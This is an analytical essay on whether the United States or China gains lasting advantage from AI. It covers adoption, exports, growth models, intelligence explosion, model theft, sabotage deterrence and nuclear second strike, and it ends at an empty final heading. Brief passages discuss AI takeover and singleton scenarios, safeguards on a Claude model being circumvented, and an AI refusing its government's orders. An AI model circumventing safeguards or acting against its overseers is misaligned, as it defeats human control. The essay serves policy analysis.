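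China's AI Plus program, which the State Council set out in 2025, aims to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, transport, energy and government. It calls for AI agents, applications and devices to reach 70% "penetration" by 2027 and 90% around the end of the decade. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes these targets as vague and hard to measure, and a local official could probably meet them by counting every phone that has a chatbot on it.

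Both sides rely on evidence that is weaker than it looks. A port terminal can run on conventional automation, and a hospital that has installed DeepSeek may hardly use it. One of Klaassen and McDonald's examples, Tsinghua University's Agent Hospital, began as a simulation in which virtual doctors treated virtual patients. Ding's count of universities predates ChatGPT and uses research as a stand-in for ordinary engineering skill. Using today's models takes less of that skill because an office worker can give them instructions in plain language.

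Ding's older evidence on business software is harder to dismiss. A company that keeps its records on paper can't ask an AI agent to search them, and China's slow adoption of cloud computing also suggests that its businesses are less ready to use AI. China may therefore be ahead in using AI in factories and phone apps but behind in offices and small businesses. Services make up most of both economies, which favors the United States, although the advantage is probably smaller than Ding's pre-2024 figures suggest.

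### Supplying the world's AI

A country might also gain power by supplying AI to other countries. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI exports program. Groups of companies can propose packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications for foreign buyers, and the government can help with loans and guarantees. The administration's AI Action Plan, published the same week, warned that countries the United States failed to supply would turn to its rivals.

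Exports bring in profits, as leading-sector theory suggests, and they may also bring leverage. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman explained that a supplier gains influence over a customer who would suffer from losing the supply and couldn't easily replace it. A country that runs its tax office on a foreign AI model is in that position if no other model can do the job.

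Closed American models fit Hirschman's description fairly well, because the company that runs them can cut off a customer at any time. In 2026, export controls forced Anthropic to suspend its Claude Fable 5 model for all users a few days after launch, when someone found a way around its safeguards. According to Rhodium Group, the episode strengthened fears among businesses and middle-sized powers that relying on American models put their sovereignty at risk.

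Chinese open-weight models appeal to the same customers because nobody in Beijing can switch off a model once a company has downloaded it. The models are also cheap and easy to adapt. Chan told Congress in April that Chinese models had passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and that developers from Japan to Africa were building on them. By September, Chinese models held the top six places on a ranking of worldwide use, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026).

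American companies use Chinese models too. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which its chief executive, Brian Chesky, has described as fast, capable and inexpensive. Chan says a growing number of Silicon Valley start-ups are making the same choice, and suggests that Washington offer American labs incentives to develop open models. Rhodium Group says high prices are pushing American businesses to reserve frontier models for the most complex work and use cheap open-weight models for more of the rest.

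Under the leading-sector theory, each American company that picks Qwen is a lost sale for an American lab, but under Ding's theory, a cheap model that makes Airbnb's customer service more efficient helps the American economy wherever the model came from. Hidden flaws in a model could be a separate security risk. Dependence is less of a concern when a company already has the model on its own servers, although if China stopped releasing new versions, the company would have to switch to avoid falling behind.

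Open-weight models therefore bring China popularity but not much money or leverage. American companies still earn far more from their models. China has stronger leverage in physical goods, because it dominates the supply of magnets, batteries and the raw materials for both. According to Rhodium Group, this dominance would let Beijing delay American production of robots and self-driving vehicles. Rhodium also expects Chinese companies to become the default suppliers of AI-enabled factory equipment in much of the developing world, unless the United States and its allies close their own markets to it and build up rival suppliers.

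An exporter that uses its leverage by restricting supply also tends to lose that leverage. Chinese labs turned to Huawei's chips after Washington restricted Nvidia's, and a government that has seen another customer lose access will look for a second supplier. An exporter therefore benefits most from its lead when it can threaten to restrict supply but rarely does so.

### What AI has added to growth so far

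Many companies that use AI can't yet show a gain from it. Klaassen and McDonald cite an MIT report that found 95% of AI deployments in the United States had no measurable effect on profit or loss. This is weak evidence about economic growth, because a company can become more productive without earning more, for instance by passing its savings on to customers. The report also predates the AI agents of 2026.

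The boom in data centers raises American GDP by less than it costs, because GDP measures what a country produces. When a cloud company buys $1 billion of servers from Taiwan, statisticians add $1 billion to investment and subtract $1 billion for imports, so GDP doesn't change. Any gain from the servers has to come later, when they are used. For now, a good part of the spending raises output in Taiwan and South Korea.

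Forecasts of the later gain vary enormously. Near the low end is Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), which multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average saving on each. Acemoglu expected AI to take over or assist with about 4.6% of tasks, by value, within ten years and to cut their cost by about 14.4%. This gives

0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066,

a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the whole decade. A gain that small would be lost in the ordinary ups and downs of two large economies.

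The method is sound for small changes, but the inputs are out of date. Acemoglu based the savings on early chatbot experiments, and AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If AI affected 30% of tasks and cut their cost by 40%, the same formula would give 12%, or a little over 1% a year, comparable to the computer boom of the 1990s. The formula also leaves out new products and faster research, where the largest gains might be.

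### When growth feeds on itself

Some economists think that AI could make growth many times faster. Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) defines explosive growth as world output growing by at least 30% a year, fast enough to double in under three years. World output now grows by about 3% a year.

The argument starts from a standard formula for a country's output:

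*Y* = *A* · *K*^α · *L*^(1−α)

*K* is the stock of machines and buildings, *L* is labor, *A* is the level of technology, and α is about 0.35. Doubling the machines alone raises output by only 27%, because each worker can use only so many. Doubling both machines and labor doubles output, but companies can't manufacture workers. This is why rich countries grow slowly, at about the pace of technological improvement.

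AI and robots that could do any job would remove that limit, because factories could build more labor. A country could then reinvest part of its output in robots and chips, which would produce more output to reinvest. If a set of robots and factories could copy itself in a year, output could double every year. AI researchers would also improve *A*, and growth would speed up further as the economy got larger.

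Later, at the Oxford research group Forethought, Davidson applied this to rivalry between countries. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that a single country could come to produce the large majority of world output without conquering anyone. The ratio between two economies stays constant if they grow at the same rate, but if larger economies grow faster, the leader keeps pulling further ahead.

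Suppose that an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. The leader starts at size 1 and grows at 10% a year, while the follower starts at 0.65, roughly China's GDP relative to America's, and grows at 6.5%. An economy that starts at size *Y*₀ then reaches, after *t* years,

*Y*(*t*) = 1 / (1/*Y*₀ − 0.1*t*).

At the start the leader is about one and a half times as large as the follower. It is twice as large after five years and more than six times as large after nine. Under the formula, the leader's output becomes infinite in year ten, so growth would have to slow before then.

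This calculation assumes that the two countries learn nothing from each other. But ideas cross borders easily, and Chinese labs have stayed about half a year behind partly by using American ideas. According to an estimate Ding cites, more than 90% of productivity improvements in rich countries come from knowledge that originated abroad. A follower that can copy the leader's robots and software grows faster than its size alone would suggest, so to outgrow the rest of the world, the leader probably has to prevent others from copying its technology as well as develop it first.

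Economists who doubt explosive growth mostly point to bottlenecks. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that tasks that are essential but hard to improve can hold back everything else. Suppose AI did 90% of all work instantly and people still had to do the other 10%. If they all moved to that remaining work, output could rise at most tenfold. Spread over a decade, a tenfold rise is 26% a year, so even a serious bottleneck would allow ten years of extraordinary growth. Growth would stay near its usual rate only if the bottleneck tasks made up much more of the economy or took much longer to automate.

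Current evidence doesn't show whether a lead in AI becomes economic power. The small gains so far prove little, because the computer boom didn't show up in productivity statistics in 1987 either, and AI that can't yet do most physical work wouldn't produce explosive growth. If capable robots arrive, the country that can build them fastest may gain the most. That could well be China, where manufacturers expect to make more than 100,000 humanoid robots a year, according to Ekonomist. An American lead in models would help to design and run robots, but it wouldn't supply the magnets needed to build them.

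### Ten years of growth

Over ten years, an economy that grows by 3% a year becomes 1.34 times as large, and one that grows by 2% becomes 1.22 times as large. If both start at the same size, the faster-growing economy ends up about 10% larger. At 30% and 10% a year, they become 13.8 and 2.6 times as large, so the faster-growing one ends up more than five times the size of the other. The table applies such rates to the United States and China, starting from an American GDP of 100 and a Chinese GDP of 65.

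| Annual growth | United States after ten years | China after ten years | China as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| US 3%, China 2% | 134 | 79 | 59% |
| US 2%, China 5% | 122 | 106 | 87% |
| US 30%, China 10% | 1,379 | 169 | 12% |
| US 10%, China 30% | 259 | 896 | 345% |

In the first case, AI wouldn't make the decade decisive. China's GDP fell from about three-quarters of America's in 2021 to about 65% in 2024, largely because of exchange rates and falling prices in China. That is already a bigger change than ten years of growing one percentage point slower would produce. The second case is closer to the growth rates both governments have reported in recent years, and the gap narrows in that case. Ten years could settle which country has the stronger economy only if growth were explosive, and the last row shows that China could be the one to benefit.

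A six-month lead wouldn't produce the third row by itself. If both economies grew by 30% a year and China started half a year later, it would end up about 12% smaller than if it had started at the same time. For China to grow at 10% while the United States grew at 30%, as in the third row, it would have to fall further behind every year. By the end of the decade, China would have grown only as much as the United States had in the first three and a half years.

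## Could a lead become permanent?

The strongest version of the decisive-decade claim is that the first country to build superintelligence could stay ahead for good. The main concept comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. A holder that used this advantage to suppress every rival would create what Bostrom calls a "singleton", a world order with one decision-maker at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy.

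Bostrom thought the outcome would depend heavily on how long AI took to get from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If it took days or weeks, the first project would probably finish before the second had started, whereas over decades several projects would make the transition at the same time. Either outcome was possible if the transition took an intermediate length of time.

Bostrom's "projects" could belong to companies or governments. In 2024 Aschenbrenner applied the idea to the United States and China. He pointed to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with technology perhaps two or three decades ahead of Iraq's routed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground campaign. He expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, so that each advance speeds up the next. If that compressed decades of research into a few years, a lead of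 a year or two could give as large a military advantage as the coalition had.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this family of views the "dominance doctrine". Under this doctrine, AI takes over AI research and speeds up progress. The leading country gets the speed-up first and pulls away, and its rival can neither copy the results nor stop the work. The leader then develops weapons that overcome even a nuclear arsenal. The doctrine also assumes that the leader can control what it builds, which many researchers doubt.

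Amadori and colleagues also quote an early pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Those models now exist, and the best Chinese models are still only somewhat more than half a year behind. But the later cycles have barely begun, so the prediction could still come true.

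### An eight-month lag when progress speeds up

Suppose a follower is eight months behind a leader, and AI doubles the speed of research once it reaches a certain threshold of capability. After the leader crosses that threshold, it makes two months' worth of progress every month, measured at the old pace. The follower continues at the old pace and reaches the threshold eight months later, when the leader is 16 months' worth of progress ahead. Both then move at double speed, and the gap stays at 16.

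The follower still matches each of the leader's advances eight months later, but the capability gap has doubled because each month now brings twice as much progress as before.

Now suppose that the speed doubles again at two further thresholds, 16 and 48 months' worth of progress beyond the first.

| Months after the leader crosses the first threshold | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Capability gap | Time lag |
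|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −8 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 8 |
| 16 | 48 | 16 | 32 | 8 |
| 24 | 112 | 48 | 64 | 8 |

After two years the gap equals more than five years of progress at the old pace, but the follower is still eight months behind. Acceleration alone therefore makes a lead bigger without making it permanent. If progress later slows, perhaps because the technology is approaching physical limits, the gap shrinks and the follower reaches the same level eight months after the leader.

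The time lag grows if the follower gets less out of its AI than the leader does. A country with fewer chips can run fewer copies of an AI researcher. In the earlier case with a single threshold, if crossing it raises the follower's speed by only half, then a year after crossing, the follower is 11 months behind instead of eight. The gap is then 22 months' worth of progress and still growing.

Copying shortens the lag. If the follower learns enough from the leader to approach the threshold at one and a half times the old speed, it crosses a little over five months after the leader and stays that far behind. If it steals the leader's best model and takes three months to put it to use, the lag is three months.

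Bostrom's fastest scenarios need speed-ups that come closer and closer together. If speed doubles again after every eight months' worth of progress, a leader starting at double speed needs four months for the first eight months' worth, two months for the next and one for the next. After seven and three-quarter months it has made 40 months' worth of progress, and the follower still hasn't reached the first threshold. The follower would still get there eventually, unless the leader used its brief period of enormous superiority to stop it.

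### Has AI started to speed up AI research?

The best evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They studied test scores for unreleased models and records of computing use, and held about 15 interviews.

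According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

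The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster.

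Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is very worried about the trend, said the debate urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

OpenAI's figures are more detailed and suggest a smaller effect. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which OpenAI published on November 18, reports that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The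 agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 29% of jobs building environments for training and testing models.

In the same data, OpenAI's models gained 16.4 points a year on the company's version of the capabilities index after August 2025. Epoch estimates that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's pace is about 17% faster, far less than double. This is a reason not to assume that every leading lab has sped up as much as Anthropic, though it doesn't refute METR, because the periods and the sets of models differ.

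The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", changed its forecasts five days after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's numbers imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could not have both. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

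They reached these dates in several ways:

- Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the ability to choose experiments worth running, gives July or September 2027.
- Extending a graph of how much research Anthropic has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only those runs of their existing model that match METR's estimate gives a median of February 2027.

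The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them start from Anthropic's data and the METR report influenced the forecast more than any other source. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is very alarmed by the trend, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% (in *Quickly, There's No Time*). He worries that some people treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than as one possibility.

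### What might slow an intelligence explosion

The bottleneck argument about economic growth applies to research too. Let *s* be the share of research time that AI can't shorten, and let AI make the rest *k* times faster. The overall speed-up is then

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*).

If half of research work is coding and AI makes coding 12 times as fast, research as a whole goes 1.85 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed of research. The same point about a strict bottleneck outside coding appears in a discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher.

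This helps explain how Anthropic's staff could say that AI let them work up to 12 times faster in a year when the company's progress only doubled. But METR called the staff estimates very weak evidence, because they came from casual polls on Slack.

The limit moves when AI learns to do the remaining half. Researchers at OpenAI still think they are better than AI at picking promising directions, and they credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. One of them, who works on the first stage of training, told the company that he wasn't at all sure this advantage would last. People who forecast an intelligence explosion are largely predicting that the advantage will end.

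In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that forecasters have relied too much on benchmarks, whose tasks are tidier than real work. OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks, though some forecasts imply that by next year AI will complete projects that take people years. Naam adds that the length of task the agents can do with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply.

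Naam is right that research inside a lab is a better test than a benchmark. But the success rate on those tasks doubled in seven months, and the rate on longer ones nearly tripled. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents. If the tasks are now harder, the figures understate the improvement.

Experiments need compute as well as people. An AI can propose a thousand ways to train a better model, but the lab has to try them on a limited number of chips, and new chip factories take years to build. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) says that with so many potential bottlenecks, overall progress probably won't keep pace with the growth in code and experiments.

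Ideas also get harder to find. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the condition for an intelligence explosion driven by better software alone. Suppose that doubling all the research ever done on AI software doubles the software's efficiency *r* times. The same chips can then run more AI researchers, who do more research. This feedback accelerates progress if *r* is above 1. If *r* is below 1, progress slows unless companies keep adding chips.

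METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which is probably the most important part for this question.

A compute bottleneck would slow an intelligence explosion, but it could also make the American lead last longer. Labs with more compute can already test more ideas, and Anthropic expects that advantage to grow as AI does more of the research. In that case, the follower's speed would rise by only half. Chip controls might then matter more than which country had the better model when the acceleration began.

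### Could China copy the results?

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Its design was close to the American one, which the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies had passed on. Without the spies, Soviet scientists might have needed another year or two. The United States had overwhelming technical superiority in the late 1940s but didn't use it to stop the Soviet program.

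Stealing from an AI lab may be easier than stealing from the Manhattan Project was, because a model's weights are a computer file. Kimi K3's would take up a few terabytes, which fits on a single large disk. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, notes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that an outsider reportedly hacked OpenAI in 2023 and that prosecutors charged a Chinese citizen in 2024 with stealing AI secrets from Google. In May 2025 Anthropic announced protections against sophisticated criminals and similar groups, which is a lower standard than protection against a determined government.

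Lifland and colleagues think that if an American lab trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and maybe the weights. The recipe might be worth more in the long run, because someone who understands it can train the next model, while stolen weights provide only one model, which goes out of date within months when progress is fast.

Stealing an AI model doesn't give the thief any chips to run it on. If China stole a model that can do research but had a tenth as much compute as the United States, it could run about a tenth as many copies. The theft would close the gap between the two countries' models, but the country with more chips would immediately start to pull ahead again, and the thief would have to keep stealing to stay level.

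Distillation and published ideas have helped Chinese labs so far, but they may also become less useful. Outsiders can't query a model that a lab keeps for its own use in order to distill it. Anthropic is guarding its methods too. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, defended the redactions in METR's report partly because revealing the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

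Secrecy might stretch a lag of eight months to a year or more, but it seems unlikely to keep the basic ideas for decades from a country with some of the world's best AI researchers. Researchers change jobs and talk to one another, and just knowing that something is possible helps a follower, as it did with reasoning models.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A country that can't catch up might try to stop the leader. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that any great power would act to stop a rival from building superintelligence, because sole possession might make the rival as overwhelming "as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs".

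Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a standoff they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to dominate through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals could start with spying and hidden cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then attack a data center's power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the data center. Data centers are large, easy to find and hard to defend. Knowing this, each state would hold back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make the threat more stable by agreeing on the steps of escalation and building data centers away from cities.

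Critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear deterrence works. Retaliation follows a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, whereas sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds. A government therefore has to judge which training run is dangerous, and satellite photographs of data centers help little with that. If the decisive stage lasted only a few months, it might end while the government was still arguing about the evidence.

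Sabotage may also achieve too little. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly created, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them. An AI lab can restore a damaged training run from a saved copy and spread its work over several sites. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage "probably won't work". David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has instead proposed changes to bring the scheme closer to meeting the conditions for deterrence.

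Bombing would do more lasting damage, but Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026) find it hard to imagine either superpower attacking a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. They accept that a government might take the risk if it could see that its rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion.

That depends on what the government expects to lose. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, starts from the premise that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power. If Chinese leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction, or trust their nuclear weapons to protect them, they have little reason to threaten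 anyone's data centers.

The scheme therefore seems too unreliable to guarantee that nobody builds superintelligence first. It still threatens a leader who hopes to pull away undisturbed, because the trailing side can attempt sabotage without being sure it will work. The leader could also sabotage its rival, and its better AI would probably make it more effective. Repeated, deniable cyberattacks on Chinese labs might prolong an American lead without a war, though China would eventually notice and respond.

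### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

China can refuse an order to shut down its AI program as long as it can destroy American cities. A lead therefore gives a country a decisive strategic advantage only if that country can overcome the other side's "second strike", its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

Nuclear states protect their ability to retaliate by making their weapons hard to find. Submarines hide in the ocean, and trucks carry missiles along roads and through tunnels. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment discuss the main ways AI might threaten this arrangement. It might locate all the weapons so that an attacker could destroy them at once, disable the networks leaders use to give orders, or make missile defense much better. They think AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence.

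Aschenbrenner is more confident that a nuclear deterrent could fail. He imagines sensors that find an enemy's weapons, billions of tiny drones that disable them, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

James Fearon replies in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a disarming attack has to work almost perfectly the first time, and nobody can rehearse it. Suppose that the defender has 100 submarines and mobile launchers, and that the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each. The chance of destroying them all is

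0.99^100 ≈ 0.37,

so at least one probably survives, and a single Chinese missile submarine carries 12 missiles. For a 90% chance of getting them all, the attacker needs 99.9% against each one. This treats the attacks as independent, which they wouldn't be. A leak in the defender's communications could expose many launchers together, and a bug in the attacker's software could spare many together. Fearon's point is that even a very intelligent system couldn't reliably estimate the odds, because it would have no real trials to learn from.

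The defender can also make the problem harder by building decoys, choosing routes at random so that no intelligence can predict them, and cutting its command systems off from outside networks. If the oceans became transparent, China could put missile submarines in Qinghai Lake, where no enemy submarine can follow, and the United States could use Lake Superior. Edward Geist of RAND, whom Fearon cites, goes further, arguing that combining the data from all the necessary sensors may be beyond any computer.

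Missile defense has the same difficulty. New kinds of missile can change course unpredictably, and cheap decoys multiply the number of objects a defender has to track. Even a perfect missile defense wouldn't stop a bomb that arrives by another route. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defenses. Fearon points out that smugglers bring large amounts of drugs into the United States, and a desperate state could try to smuggle in a nuclear device.

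The Pentagon estimated that China had about 600 warheads in 2024, far fewer than the United States, which leaves it a smaller margin of safety. If an American breakthrough took one year and China's countermeasures took five, China's arsenal could be dangerously exposed in between. But the attacker would also have to manufacture far more sensors, drones and interceptors than the defender needs decoys. A decisive advantage of this kind probably requires an explosion in production as well as in intelligence, without the other side noticing in time. Cyberattacks don't require factories, but Fearon expects their effects to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender recovered.

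Rendall and colleagues object that people may be no better at judging what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent than gorillas are at judging how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against certainty, but it applies equally to confident predictions that superintelligence would win. Fearon's argument also relies mostly on limits that don't depend on anyone's intelligence, such as missing information and the time it takes to build things. He concedes he has no answer to an AI that could manipulate a country's leaders at will.

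A superintelligence might also refuse to help its own country disempower others. Delaney suggests in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that such a refusal would strongly counteract a decisive advantage. A government set on dominance would presumably try to train the AI to comply, so this check would work only if the developers or the law prevented that.

If deterrence holds, an AI lead can still change what the two countries fight over and who gives way. Fearon compares war between states without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may outbid the stronger one. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion. Better AI could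 help the United States defend Taiwan, or help China take it, but it wouldn't determine how much risk each government would accept over the island.

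## Is it a race, and is China running in it?

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development, and President Trump turned them down. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*. Critics of the race framing dispute two assumptions behind his answer: that a country can win AI and that China is trying to.

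### Battleships, telephones and airliners

The political scientist Samuel Huntington defined an arms race in 1958 as a competitive peacetime build-up of weapons by two states or alliances that have conflicting aims or fear each other. Before the First World War, Britain and Germany each built battleships largely because the other was building them. The contest was over who would be stronger if war came, and it had no finish line. It eased around 1912, when Germany gave its army priority.

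In an innovation race, whoever reaches the goal first takes nearly everything. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876, and Bell got the patent.

Boeing and Airbus are in an open-ended rivalry. They have taken turns leading the market, and the company in second place still sells hundreds of airliners a year. Boeing rushed its 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus model, and American regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months after two crashes. Taking large risks to be first can make sense when second place is worth nothing, but it rarely does in a rivalry like theirs.

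The Trump administration's AI Action Plan treats AI as an innovation race that America must win "just like we won the space race". Many scholars reject the older label "AI arms race". Paul Scharre, a defense analyst, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, and that armed forces were spending too little on it to meet the usual definition of an arms race. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University argue in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (roughly "Beyond the Trap of the Nuclear Analogy", 2025) that comparing AI with nuclear weapons overlooks how differently the two technologies work. Comparing today's rivalry to the Cold War also leaves out other actors, which in AI include Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean chip suppliers.

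Military AI fits Huntington's definition better. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that military AI will be a race in which "speed wins". The Pentagon's request for AI spending rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, but the 2024 figure was only about 0.2% of its total budget request. For 2026 it asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, a broader category, which came to a little over 1% of the total. Spending is growing fast, but in an arms race each side's build-up also has to respond to the other's, and China doesn't publish comparable figures. The two countries may be in the early stages of an arms race in military AI, but civilian uses of AI aren't part of it.

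### Where is the finish line?

The law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson argue in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (2026) that AI has no equivalent of planting a flag on the Moon, because if one country builds a powerful system first, its rival will soon build a similar one. The only lasting way to win a military race would therefore be to conquer the rival, destroy its ability to do AI research, or frighten it into permanent submission. Arbel and Tokson think politicians who have this in mind should say so openly, so that voters can judge it.

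They also argue that a leader who speeds up tends to speed up the follower too, as OpenAI did when its o1 model showed other labs that reasoning models worked. They make an exception for technologies such as extreme ultraviolet lithography and stealth aircraft, which depend on factories and on skills learned by doing.

This explains why leads in AI models are short, but moving fast can still be useful. A leader can help its rival advance and still stay ahead, as American labs did through several such breakthroughs.

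The most plausible finish line is AI that improves itself. Arbel and Tokson doubt that reaching it first would give a lasting advantage, citing diminishing returns and limits on hardware and electricity. METR has since reported faster progress at Anthropic, which makes diminishing returns look less imminent.

An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says American labs may reach superintelligence first but Chinese labs will probably follow closely, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb. It questions only whether getting there first would bring a decisive strategic advantage, and it frames the goal as winning "the AI future" rather than a race.

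Much of the disagreement about the word "race" is therefore about whether AI could give one country a decisive strategic advantage. If a lead of a few months could let one country overcome all its rivals, AI would resemble the race for the telephone patent; otherwise it is more like the market for airliners. Anthropic, as we saw, rejects the image of a finish line but urges the United States to break away from China this year. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, has defined winning as 80% of the world using American technology, but a country can lose that market share within a few years.

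### Five contests at once

Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under President Biden, and Jim Mitre of RAND describe five races rather than one in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, a summary of their essay in Foreign Affairs.

| Contest | How Kahl and Mitre see it |
|---|---|
| Building the most capable models | The United States has a narrow and fragile lead |
| Putting AI to use in armed forces and intelligence agencies | China has a structural advantage, because the state can direct commercial technology to the military |
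| Putting AI to use in the economy | The United States is strong in software, and China leads in factories and robots |
| Supplying the world's AI infrastructure | The United States concentrates on wealthy partners, while China offers "good enough" systems to poorer countries |
| The "race to the bottom" on safety | Both countries are tempted to cut corners, and both should avoid this race |

Kahl and Mitre warn that the United States could reach the frontier first and still lose the broader contest. Their list of contests is useful because different policies help in each. Keeping a model secret may protect a research lead, but it doesn't win foreign customers. Some of their verdicts are open to dispute. For instance, Jeffrey Ding finds that China is worse than the United States at moving technology between civilian industry and the military.

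Only the contest to build the most capable models has a possible finish line, and only if AI can cause an intelligence explosion. Kahl and Mitre also want Washington and Beijing to share information about AI incidents and safety practices while they compete, as the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit nuclear dangers.

Kahl took the argument further in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, January 2026), writing that the two countries are not converging on the same path to AI leadership. If he is right, the United States may be pursuing AGI while China is mostly pursuing other goals.

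### The case that China isn't racing to AGI

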